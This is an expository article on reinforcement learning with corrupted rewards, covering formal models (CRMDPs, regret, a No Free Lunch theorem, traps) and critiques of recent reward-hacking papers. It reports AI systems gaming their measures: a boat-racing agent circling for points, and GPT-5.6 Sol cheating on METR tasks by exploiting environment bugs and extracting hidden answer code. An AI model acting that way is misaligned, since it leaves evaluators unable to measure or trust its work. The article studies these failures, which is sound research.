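# Reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards and observations: formal models and safe exploration

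## Rewards, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a numerical reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designers use the reward to define success but don't specify how the agent should achieve it.

That measure can be wrong. A sensor may fail, a program that scores the agent may contain a bug, or a human supervisor may misjudge what happened. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) groups such failures as the reward corruption problem, in which the agent must come close to optimising the reward its designers meant, although the reward data it learns from may be corrupt. The paper's formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical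 description of the situation a reinforcement learning agent faces.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is a choice the agent can make in that state. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Everitt and colleagues use finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1.

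A cleaning robot, loosely adapted from one of their examples, works in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a shower. These three rooms are the states. In each room the robot can stay or go to either of the others. If the wheels slipped one time in ten, T(kitchen | hall, go to kitchen) would be 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the robot would still be in the hall. The arithmetic below assumes that the floor is dry, so every move succeeds, and that the robot starts in the hall. A step spent in the kitchen, where there is much to clean, earns 0.8. The hall and the shower are clean and earn 0.

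Designers often care about what the agent does rather than where it is. Everitt and colleagues point out that rewards that depend only on the state can capture this if there are more states. For example, to reward wiping the kitchen floor, a designer can make "in the kitchen, floor just wiped" a separate state.

A history is the record of what the agent has observed and done so far, written s₀ r₀ a₁ s₁ r₁ … aₙ sₙ rₙ. A policy is a rule that turns any history into a next action, or into probabilities over actions. Because its input is the whole history, a policy includes the way the agent learns. "Visit each room once, then stay in the one with the highest reward" is a single policy, although the behaviour it produces changes with experience. "Always go to the kitchen" is also a policy, but it ignores the history.

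### True and observed reward

In an ordinary MDP, the reward recorded in the history is the one the agent is meant to maximise. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two rewards. The true reward, Ṙ(s), measures what the designers want. The observed reward, R̂(s), is the number the agent receives, and a corruption function determines how it differs from the true reward in each state. Suppose water short-circuits the robot's reward sensor, so that the observed reward in the shower is 1 while the true reward there is 0. The two rewards are equal in the hall and the kitchen. The history contains only observed rewards, and a robot that maximises them will stand in the shower.

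The best-known real case is an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Everitt and colleagues report that it lost every race.

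The game counted targets as its makers had programmed it to, but the researchers at OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues still treat this as reward corruption. The observed reward is the score, and the true reward is some function of the boat's final position or its finishing time. The two agree along most routes, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. "Corruption" in this literature therefore covers a badly chosen score as well as a broken sensor.

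DeepMind (2020) traces the problem more specifically to the points for targets. These were a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and, in its simplest form, adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. These bonuses sum to zero around any closed loop, so going in circles earns nothing extra, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave a positive reward on every lap.

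The same gap appears when people measure what an AI system can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, which evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability on software tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which the model should succeed half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

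METR usually marks cheating attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate beyond 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks and yields an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

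The automatic check on each task corresponds to the observed reward, and solving the task within its rules corresponds to the true reward. Two ways of handling the gap between them give estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty. Even the lowest estimate does not remove all the error. It would still count cheating that METR failed to detect as success, and it could understate a model's ability if the model cheated on a task it could have solved honestly.

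### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Ordinary reinforcement learning already copes with rewards that are wrong at random. Let the robot's i-th observation in some room be

r̂ᵢ = ṙ + β + εᵢ,

where ṙ is the true reward, β is an error that is the same on every visit, and εᵢ is a random error with mean zero, independent from one visit to the next. The average of n observations is then

ṙ + β + (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n.

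If each random error has variance σ², the last term has variance σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as visits accumulate. The fixed error β does not change with n.

Suppose that the kitchen sensor returns 1 eight times in ten and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the true reward, 0.8, and the standard deviation σ of one reading is 0.4. The average is typically off by about 0.04 after 100 visits and by about 0.004 after 10,000. To tell apart two rooms whose rewards differ by Δ, the robot needs a number of visits proportional to σ²/Δ², but if it can keep coming back, it will eventually learn the kitchen's value. In the shower, the sensor returns 1 on every visit. The readings have no scatter, so by any ordinary statistical test the robot knows the shower's value better than the kitchen's. Everitt and colleagues distinguish corruption from noise on the ground that a corrupt observed reward may not be an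 unbiased estimate of the true one.

Some systematic errors are harmless too. If β were the same in every room, it would add the same amount to every policy's total reward over a given time and leave the policies' ranking unchanged. If β differed between rooms but the robot knew its values, the robot could subtract them. The harmful errors are those that vary between states in a way the agent does not know, as when β is 1 in the shower and 0 elsewhere.

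### Regret

To judge a learning agent, researchers compare it with one that has nothing left to learn. Let μ stand for the environment: its transitions, its true rewards and the way it corrupts them. Everitt and colleagues define the expected total true reward of a policy π up to time t, from the starting state s₀, as

Gₜ(μ, π, s₀) = E[Ṙ(s₀) + Ṙ(s₁) + … + Ṙ(sₜ)],

where E is the average over all the chance events in the run. The regret of π is

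Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max over π′ of [Gₜ(μ, π′, s₀) − Gₜ(μ, π, s₀)].

The policy π′ that reaches the maximum is the informed policy, the best one available to an agent that knows it is in μ. Regret is therefore the true reward the agent loses by not knowing its environment. Both terms count true reward, so the agent generally cannot compute its own regret from its history; regret is a measure for whoever analyses the agent. The informed policy starts from s₀ and follows its own trajectory, so it is unaffected if the learner falls into a trap, from which the learner can never recover the loss.

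In the flat, the informed policy goes straight to the kitchen and stays there, collecting a total true reward of 0.8t. A robot that stands in the shower collects no true reward, so its regret is 0.8t. Its observed reward totals t, which is more than the informed policy would observe.

Now suppose the sensor works everywhere, but the robot does not know which room gives any reward. It tries the shower first, observes 0, moves to the kitchen and stays there. Its regret is 0.8 after the first step and never grows, so its average regret over t steps, 0.8/t, goes to zero.

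Regret is sublinear when Reg/t goes to zero as t grows, even if the total increases without limit. For example, a regret of √t is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, but the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. An agent with sublinear regret eventually performs, on average, as well as if it had known the environment from the start. The robot in the shower loses 0.8 at every step, so its regret is linear.

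These calculations concern one environment at a time, whereas the agent's difficulty is that it does not know which environment it is in. Theorists therefore fix an environment class M, the set of environments the agent might be in, and combine the regrets across it. Worst-case regret, the measure that Everitt and colleagues use, is the largest:

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) = max over μ in M of Reg(μ, π, s₀, t).

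Bayesian regret is the average of Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) over the environments in the class, weighted by the probability b(μ) that a belief b assigns to each environment μ. The informed policy's total true reward does not depend on what the learner does, so a policy that minimises Bayesian regret also maximises expected true reward under b.

The two measures can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0 in the hall, 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and two environments fit these observations. The shower's true reward is 0 in the first environment, where its sensor is broken, and 1 in the second, where the sensor works. The last column of the table assumes that the robot assigns a 10 percent probability to the sensor being broken.

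| Policy | Regret if the sensor is broken | Regret if the sensor works | Worst-case regret | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0.2t | 0.2t | 0.18t |
| Stay in the shower | 0.8t | 0 | 0.8t | 0.08t |
| Pick the kitchen with probability 0.8, otherwise the shower, and stay | 0.16t | 0.16t | 0.16t | 0.16t |

Choosing the shower gives the lowest Bayesian regret of the three policies, because the robot considers a fault unlikely. It also gives the highest worst-case regret, and choosing at random does better on that measure than either fixed choice. No policy brings worst-case regret below 0.16t, because the two environments produce identical observations and the robot cannot tell them apart by visiting the shower again.

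Bayesian regret is an average over environments, so a bound on worst-case regret also bounds Bayesian regret, whatever the belief. A bound on Bayesian regret gives a weaker guarantee for individual environments. Because regret is never negative, the regret in an environment μ is at most the Bayesian regret divided by b(μ), the probability the agent assigns to μ. If that probability is one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times looser, and if it is zero, there is no bound.

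### Episodes, single lifetimes and discounting

Many reinforcement learning experiments run in episodes. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, H, and then a reset returns it to the start with its memory intact. In a computer game, for example, each new race returns the boat to the starting line. Regret is then the sum over episodes of the gap in expected reward between the informed policy and the policy the agent followed in that episode. If each reward is between 0 and 1, a mistake can add at most about H to the regret, because the reset undoes its effects.

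In a single lifetime, the agent has one run and no reset. Everitt and colleagues define regret this way, as one sum from s₀ onwards. If the agent breaks something at step 10, the damage is still there at step 10,000, so trying everything once is no longer a safe way to learn. A guarantee for episodes therefore does not carry over to a robot in a real flat unless someone can repair whatever it breaks. Resets do not remove corruption either. Even if the robot begins every morning in the hall with a dry sensor, it will still get a reading of 1 in the shower.

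If an agent's lifetime has no fixed end, total reward may be infinite for good and bad policies alike. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step k by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37 percent of its full weight, and one 500 steps ahead has less than 1 percent.

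For a fixed discount factor γ, every policy has regret of at most 1/(1 − γ), even one that stays in the shower forever, so showing that discounted regret is finite does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. A more demanding test is whether (1 − γ) times the regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient. This quantity takes the place of the average loss per step. For the robot that stays in the shower, it equals 0.8γ, which approaches 0.8. For the robot that wastes its first step there and then moves to the kitchen for good, it equals 0.8γ(1 − γ), which goes to zero.

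## The corrupt reward decision process and why it cannot be solved in general

The corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP) is an MDP with an added function that turns the true reward of each state into the observed one. Everitt and colleagues introduced it to study when an agent that sees only the observed reward can still earn true reward. They proved that no agent can guarantee this in general, and that two natural kinds of agent can fail almost completely even when only two states are corrupt.

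### The model

A CRMDP is a tuple μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩. The first five components make up an ordinary MDP, in which S, A and R are the sets of possible states, actions and rewards. The corruption function C takes a state and a true reward and returns an observed reward. With Cₛ as shorthand for C in state s, the observed reward is

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

A state is non-corrupt if Cₛ returns every reward unchanged. In the flat with the short-circuiting sensor, this holds in the hall and the kitchen. In the shower, Cₛ(r) = 1 for every r, so the sensor's reading carries no information about the true reward. Some other corruption functions preserve this information. If Cₛ(r) = 1 − r, for example, a robot that knew this could recover the true reward by subtracting the reading from 1.

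The model also covers wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward channel. Everitt and colleagues represent wireheading as a set of states where the observed reward differs greatly from the true one.

Replacing Ṙ with R̂ gives the observed MDP, μ̂ = ⟨S, A, R, T, R̂⟩. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in the flat learns to solve μ̂, whose best policy is to go to the shower and stay there.

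The probability of each observed history depends only on the policy, T and R̂. If two CRMDPs have the same T and R̂, each policy therefore produces the same distribution over observed histories in both, however long it runs and however much their true rewards differ. All the negative results about CRMDPs below rely on this fact.

The model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes, whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states, corrupt signals about the state, and corruption that the agent can influence as open questions.

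An environment class M contains every combination of a transition function, a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C, each taken from its own set of possible functions. If a robot has a floor plan, for instance, only one transition function is possible, and the robot is uncertain only about Ṙ and C.

Suppose that rewards in the flat can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and that the robot observes 0 in the hall, 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. If M allows every true reward function and every corruption function, all 6³ = 216 ways of assigning true rewards to the three rooms fit these observations, because for each assignment some corruption function produces exactly what the robot observes.

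### The No Free Lunch theorem

The name recalls the No Free Lunch theorems that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, according to which all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The CRMDP version assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that M allows all true reward functions and all corruption functions. Then, for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

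Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(M, π′, s₀, t).

In words, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image μ⁻. The mirror image has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward is Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s), and its corruption function is C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The two reversals cancel, so the observed rewards are the same:

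C⁻ₛ(Ṙ⁻(s)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

Because M allows all functions, it contains μ⁻ whenever it contains μ. For the flat, the pair looks like this:

| Room | Observed reward in both | True reward in μ | True reward in μ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror image, the reading in the shower is correct and the kitchen is the worst room.

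A policy π behaves in the same way in μ and μ⁻, because it receives the same observations. Wherever it goes, the true rewards of that state in the two environments add up to 1. Let L = t + 1 be the number of rewards that the total Gₜ adds up, from step 0 to step t. With s₀ left out of the notation,

Gₜ(μ, π) + Gₜ(μ⁻, π) = L.

Let B(μ) be the largest total true reward any policy can collect in μ, and W(μ) the smallest. The policy that does worst in μ does best in the mirror image, so B(μ⁻) = L − W(μ). The largest regret any policy can have in μ is B(μ) − W(μ). Let μ* be the environment where this gap is largest. Its gap equals the highest worst-case regret of any policy over the whole class.

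Now add up the regrets of an arbitrary policy π in μ* and its mirror image:

[B(μ*) − Gₜ(μ*, π)] + [B(μ*⁻) − Gₜ(μ*⁻, π)] = B(μ*) + L − W(μ*) − L = B(μ*) − W(μ*).

Because π's regrets in the two environments add up to the gap, at least one of them must be at least half the maximum regret, which proves the theorem.

In the flat, the gap is largest when one room other than the hall, where the robot starts, has a true reward of 1 and the remaining rooms have 0. The informed policy then collects a total reward of t over t steps, and the worst policy collects nothing. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least t/2, so the loss per step does not shrink below half a unit over time. More computing power does not help either, because the proof covers every rule for choosing actions from histories.

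Everitt and colleagues explain the theorem with a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead. This is a good decision if the shower's reward is corrupt, but the corrupt reward could instead be the one for cakes, and the robot's observations do not favour either hypothesis. They do not find the theorem surprising, because when the class includes every possible corruption function, there is no connection between observed and true reward.

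The proof needs only μ* and its mirror image, not a class of all functions, so two environments can be enough to make the true reward unlearnable.

### Is every agent as bad as a random one?

In their conclusions, Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem more loosely, writing that no agent can outperform a random one without an assumption about the corruption. The theorem compares policies with the worst policy, not a random one, and allows a factor of two between them.

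Suppose an environment, adapted from a later example in the paper, has two states and 100 actions. One action leads to state 1, and the other 99 lead to state 2. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random spends 99 percent of its time in state 2. If the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, its regret is 0.99 per step. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose a state and then stays there has an average regret of at most 0.5 per step, whatever the true rewards are. This is the lowest worst-case regret the theorem permits, about half that of the random agent.

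The looser statement does hold on average. If a belief assigns the same probability to each environment and its mirror image, every policy has an expected total true reward of L/2, because its totals in the two environments add up to L. Careful learning, standing in the shower and acting at random are then equally good in expectation.

It also holds for worst-case regret in the flat if the random agent chooses among rooms. Whatever the robot observes, there is at least one room where it spends no more than a third of its later steps on average. The class includes an environment with the same observations where that room has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. The worst-case regret is therefore at least 2t/3, above the theorem's bound of t/2. A robot that picks one of the three rooms at random and stays there has a worst-case regret of exactly 2t/3.

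### Assumptions that limit the corruption

A useful guarantee requires a class that excludes the mirror images, for example by limiting the number of corrupt states. A state that is non-corrupt in μ is corrupt in the mirror image, where its corruption function is C⁻ₛ(x) = 1 − x. The mirror image of a flat with one faulty reading has faults in all three rooms, so a robot that knew at most one room was corrupt could rule it out.

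Everitt and colleagues call this limited reward corruption. The assumption has two parts:

- Every state in a known set, the safe states, is non-corrupt.
- At most q of the remaining states, the risky states, are corrupt.

The safe states might be those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, where its designers have checked the sensors. The agent doesn't know which risky states are corrupt. The assumption has no effect if there are no safe states and q equals the number of states, and it rules out corruption if q = 0.

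They considered limiting the size of the errors instead. If the observed reward never differed from the true one by more than ε, a policy that maximised observed reward would lose at most 2ε per step, because its own rewards could look up to ε too high and those of the informed policy up to ε too low. But all their examples violate this assumption for any small ε, including the shower example, where the error is 1.

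To make their next negative result stronger, they add a second assumption, the easy environment, which removes other reasons why an agent might fail. It has three conditions:

- The environment is communicating. Whichever two states one picks, some policy gets from one to the other in a finite expected time, so there are no traps.
- In every state, the agent has an action that keeps it there.
- For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

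The third condition requires high true rewards to be common. If n risky states are sorted by true reward, the lowest reward must be at least 1/n, the second lowest at least 2/n, and so on up to the highest, which must be 1. This excludes cases in which the only good state among many worthless ones has an observed reward of 0. The flat satisfies the first two conditions but not the third, because two of its three rooms have a true reward of 0.

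Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, outside toy examples, agents rarely have so much control over where they are. They consider a weaker form of the third condition plausible in many practical settings, because there are usually many ways to get reward. Unrealistically favourable conditions strengthen a negative result, because an agent's failure under them cannot be blamed on the layout of the environment.

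### Two agents

Both of the agents tested begin with a belief b that assigns a positive probability b(μ) to every environment μ in a countable class M, but they maximise different quantities.

The RL agent maximises expected observed reward. It chooses the policy π that maximises Σ b(μ) Ĝₜ(μ, π, s₀), where the sum runs over all environments in M and Ĝₜ is the expected total of R̂ up to time t. Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for states and actions, converges to this behaviour in simple settings.

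The CR agent (for "corrupt reward") maximises expected true reward by choosing the policy with the highest value of Σ b(μ) Gₜ(μ, π, s₀). It treats an observed reward as evidence about the true reward, with no value in itself. Everitt and colleagues suggest that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers what a person wants from the person's actions, may be a way to build such an agent.

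When the time t is long, both agents usually explore first and then settle on what looks best. They differ in the flat, where the RL agent goes to the shower whatever it believes about the sensor. If the CR agent assigns a probability p to the sensor being broken and the shower being worthless, the shower's expected true reward is 1 − p, so the agent prefers the kitchen, which gives 0.8, whenever p is above 0.2. This might suggest that the CR agent does well when few states can be corrupt and many are good.

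### How both agents can lose five sixths of the reward

Theorem 16 of the paper shows that this expectation is wrong. For n risky states and any limit q from 2 to n, some class of CRMDPs satisfies both assumptions but gives both agents a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step. (In the conference version, Everitt and colleagues use the total number of states instead of n, which is the same if no state is safe.) The result for the CR agent requires a mild condition on the belief b.

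Suppose the robot is in a building with six rooms. All six are risky, and at most two are corrupt. The robot can move from any room to any other, or stay where it is. It visits all six and observes the rewards in the second column of the table. The remaining columns give three environments that produce these observations.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward, no corrupt rooms | True reward, rooms 1 and 6 corrupt | True reward, rooms 1 and 5 corrupt |
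|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

All three environments satisfy the condition that good rooms are plentiful. The construction needs two corrupt rooms. If only room 6 were corrupt, with a true reward of 1/6, two rooms would give 1/6 and none would give 1, which the easy-environment assumption excludes.

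The RL agent settles in room 6. If rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, it earns 1/6 per step, while the informed policy stays in room 1 and earns 1. The reward the agent loses while exploring the building is finite and doesn't affect the long-run average, so its long-run regret is 5/6 per step. No policy could do worse, because every room has a true reward of at least 1/6. With 100 risky states, the regret would be 0.99 per step.

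The CR agent may settle in a different room, but it can still lose reward there. Suppose it assigns probability p to room 6 having a true reward of 1/6 and otherwise trusts the reading. The expected true reward of room 6 is then 1 − 5p/6. If it trusts the reading of 5/6 in room 5, it moves there once p exceeds 1/5. But in the last column of the table, room 5 gives 1/6, while rooms 1 and 6 give 1, so it again loses 5/6 per step.

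Even a robot that believes low readings indicate high true rewards can do badly, since it might settle in room 1 and earn only 1/6 in the environment where nothing is corrupt. Whichever room the CR agent prefers, the class contains an environment with the same observations in which that room has a true reward of 1/6 and another room has a true reward of 1.

### Why treating reward as evidence does not help

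The weakness of the CR agent comes from Bayes' rule. Let μ and μ′ be two environments with the same transitions and observed rewards. Any observed history h is equally probable in both, so

b(μ | h) / b(μ′ | h) = b(μ) / b(μ′).

If two environments produce the same readings, the ratio of their probabilities is the same after a million steps as before the first. By visiting all the rooms, the robot can rule out environments that would have produced other readings. Its choice among the remaining environments depends entirely on the belief its designers gave it at the start.

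One can object that this test is too harsh, because the CR agent maximises expected true reward by definition and so has the lowest possible Bayesian regret. If a robot assigns probability 0.001 to rooms 1 and 6 being corrupt in the way shown, that environment adds less than 0.001 per step to its Bayesian regret. Designers who knew how often and where such faults occur could build this into b, and the CR agent would then be the best choice on average.

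The objection is correct, but only if the robot starts with an accurate belief about corruption, and no later observation can correct a mistake in that belief. The theorem concerns agents without this knowledge. Everitt and colleagues note that someone who knew exactly how observed reward relates to true reward could define a non-corrupt reward function and would not need the model.

Theorem 16 also applies to only some classes. Suppose the readings in the six rooms are the same, but the designers know that only rooms 1 and 6 can be corrupt. A robot with this knowledge could stay in room 5 and lose at most 1/6 per step. Limited corruption does harm in the theorem because the agent doesn't know where the corruption is.

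The condition on the CR agent's belief is that, in at least one environment of the class, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all others after the agent has visited every state. For any non-trivial class, almost all beliefs satisfy this condition, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero in the space of possible beliefs.

The exceptions are some highly uniform beliefs that leave several states tied. For example, if all six rooms can be corrupt, a robot might consider every assignment of the true rewards 1/6, 2/6, …, 1 to the rooms equally likely, whatever the sensors show. All six rooms then tie with an expected true reward of 7/12.

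If the robot always breaks the tie in favour of room 1, its regret is 5/6 per step in an environment where room 1 has the lowest true reward. If it instead picks one of the six rooms at random and stays there, its expected true reward is 7/12 in every such environment, so its regret is 5/12 per step. Random choice can therefore have a lower worst-case regret than either of the two agents in the theorem. Quantilising agents build on this by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards.

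### Newer impossibility claims

Reward hacking usually means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Papers from 2026 argue that it is inevitable, for reasons mostly unrelated to mirror images.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. In its model, N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs about M tasks and exchange messages. Each task has a finite number D of possible states and an objective function f that assigns each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents agree when, for every task, any two agents' expected values of f differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

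He proves several lower bounds on the resources needed to reach agreement. His Proposition 3 concerns agents with unlimited computing power who first establish a common belief and whose messages each carry limited evidence. For some objectives and initial beliefs, they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart their beliefs start. This bound rises linearly with the number of states.

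Proposition 5 concerns agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. When two agents' beliefs differ by ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message, because the two distributions are hard to tell apart with fewer. Nayebi constructs a case in which the beliefs differ about a very rare event and ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states. The number of samples then grows exponentially with D. For 50 states, it is on the order of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

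Nayebi concludes from these two propositions, in his discussion, that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", but this is an interpretation of the results. Neither proposition defines reward hacking or contains an agent that optimises a reward, and both concern specially constructed beliefs. Even if agreement requires a lot of resources, reward hacking follows only if training leaves some rare and harmful states unexamined and the agent then finds and exploits them. This is plausible, but Nayebi does not prove it. His example, in which the resources required far exceed the number of atoms in the universe, comes from an upper bound on one method, so it does not show that agreement has to require that much.

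The obstacle also differs from the one in a CRMDP, because Nayebi's computationally limited agents can evaluate f in any state without corruption. He proves that agents with unlimited computing power reach agreement after a finite number of messages, at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). More samples and messages would solve the problem, though obtaining enough of them may be infeasible, whereas more samples do not help the robot in the shower.

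*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards tasks that their employer can measure. In the adapted model, an AI agent divides limited effort among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. The designers give dimension i a weight wᵢ. The agent gives it the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, where rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not. The parameter λ, called the alignment gap, measures how far the score drives the agent's behaviour in place of the designers' goal.

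They prove that whenever λ is between 0 and 1 and K is smaller than N, the agent divides its effort suboptimally, which leaves the designers worse off. For example, suppose there are two dimensions with equal weights, quality is the square root of effort, λ is one half, and the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with rᵢ = wᵢ = 1. The agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the first dimension, and total quality is 1.34 instead of the 1.41 that an even split, the best division, would give.

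The abstract presents reward hacking as inevitable under any alignment method, but the proof assumes the alignment gap. At λ = 0, the agent's weights equal the designers' weights and the distortion disappears. Wang and Huang also claim that distortion grows as the evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions, but the proposition they cite, their first, shows only that some distortion exists. Extending the example above to 100 dimensions, with the evaluation still covering one, reduces the loss in total quality from about 0.07 out of 1.41 to about 0.05 out of 10. The model also does not address learnability, since the agent has no uncertainty about the true reward to resolve.

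*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more direct and partly positive result on learning from faulty rewards. It studies a way of training language models in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and training makes accepted answers more likely. Let TPR be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and FPR the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In the paper's mathematical model, the outcome depends on the sign of J = TPR − FPR. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. A verifier that accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones is therefore good enough in this model.

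The condition treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers, every wrong answer of one particular kind, and 10 percent of all other wrong answers. If that one kind initially makes up 1 percent of wrong answers, J starts at about 0.79. Yet training on observed reward would favour this kind of wrong answer, because it receives an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer.

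## Corrupt states, unknown states and traps

Whether an agent should visit a state it has never been in depends on how the visit would affect its knowledge and its later options. In an unknown state the signals are reliable, so the agent learns about the state by visiting it. In a corrupt state the signals are wrong, so the agent learns nothing or comes to believe something false. In a trap the signals may be accurate, but by the time the agent receives them, it can no longer recover what it has lost.

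Visiting a state can make an agent's belief about that state's reward less accurate. Suppose the cleaning robot considers the shower's true reward equally likely to be 0 or 1. Independently, it assigns a 10 percent probability to the sensor short-circuiting there and showing 1 whatever the true reward. If the robot observes 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a true reward of 1 from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If the sensor is in fact broken and the true reward is 0, the robot's belief is now further from the truth, and later visits cannot correct it because they produce the same reading.

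A state can be both corrupt and a trap. If the water permanently destroys the sensor, its readings will be unreliable in every room from then on, even after the robot dries off.

### Two rooms

A robot stands in a corridor between two rooms. One room has a true reward of 1 per step and the other 0, but the robot does not know which is which. It has t steps to spend in the rooms. The environment class contains two environments, one with the good room on the left and the other with it on the right, and the informed policy collects a total reward of t in both.

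Suppose the doors stay open and the readings are correct. The robot enters the left room. If it observes 1, it stays, and if it observes 0, it crosses to the right room for the remaining t − 1 steps. Its regret is 0 or 1, however long the run. Tossing a coin to choose the first room lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1/2.

Now suppose that the door locks behind the robot. Let p be the probability that it chooses the left room. Its regret is (1 − p)t if the good room is on the left and pt if it is on the right. These add up to t, so the worst-case regret is at least t/2, and a fair coin toss achieves this bound. Waiting in the corridor does not help, because nothing the robot observes there depends on which room is good. The robot learns which room is good one step after entering, when it can no longer leave.

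In the last version the doors stay open, but the sensor shows 1 in both rooms. The robot's observations are the same in both environments, so it spends the same expected number of steps, n, in the left room. Its regret is t − n if the good room is on the left and n if it is on the right. These sum to t, so the worst-case regret is again at least t/2. This is a small instance of the mirror-image argument behind the No Free Lunch theorem.

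| Kind of room | Can the robot go back? | Are the readings correct? | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Trap | No | Yes | t/2 |
| Corrupt | Yes | No | t/2 |

Traps and corrupt rooms have equal bounds but differ in practice. With the doors open, the robot can spend half its time in each room and collect t/2 for certain. Once locked in a room, it collects everything or nothing. If a technician tells the robot at step k which room is good, a robot with a faulty sensor can go there, and its regret is at most k. A robot locked in the wrong room can't use the information. A remedy for corruption can therefore limit the damage even if it arrives late, whereas a remedy for traps has to work before the agent enters one.

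Unknown states become more like traps as the way back gets longer. Suppose a locked door opens from the inside with probability 1/D at each step, so that leaving takes D steps on average. A robot that picks its room by coin toss and runs for t steps then has a regret of about D/2 if t is much larger than D, and about t/2 if t is much smaller. If D is a million, the locked room is in practice a trap for a robot that runs for a thousand steps.

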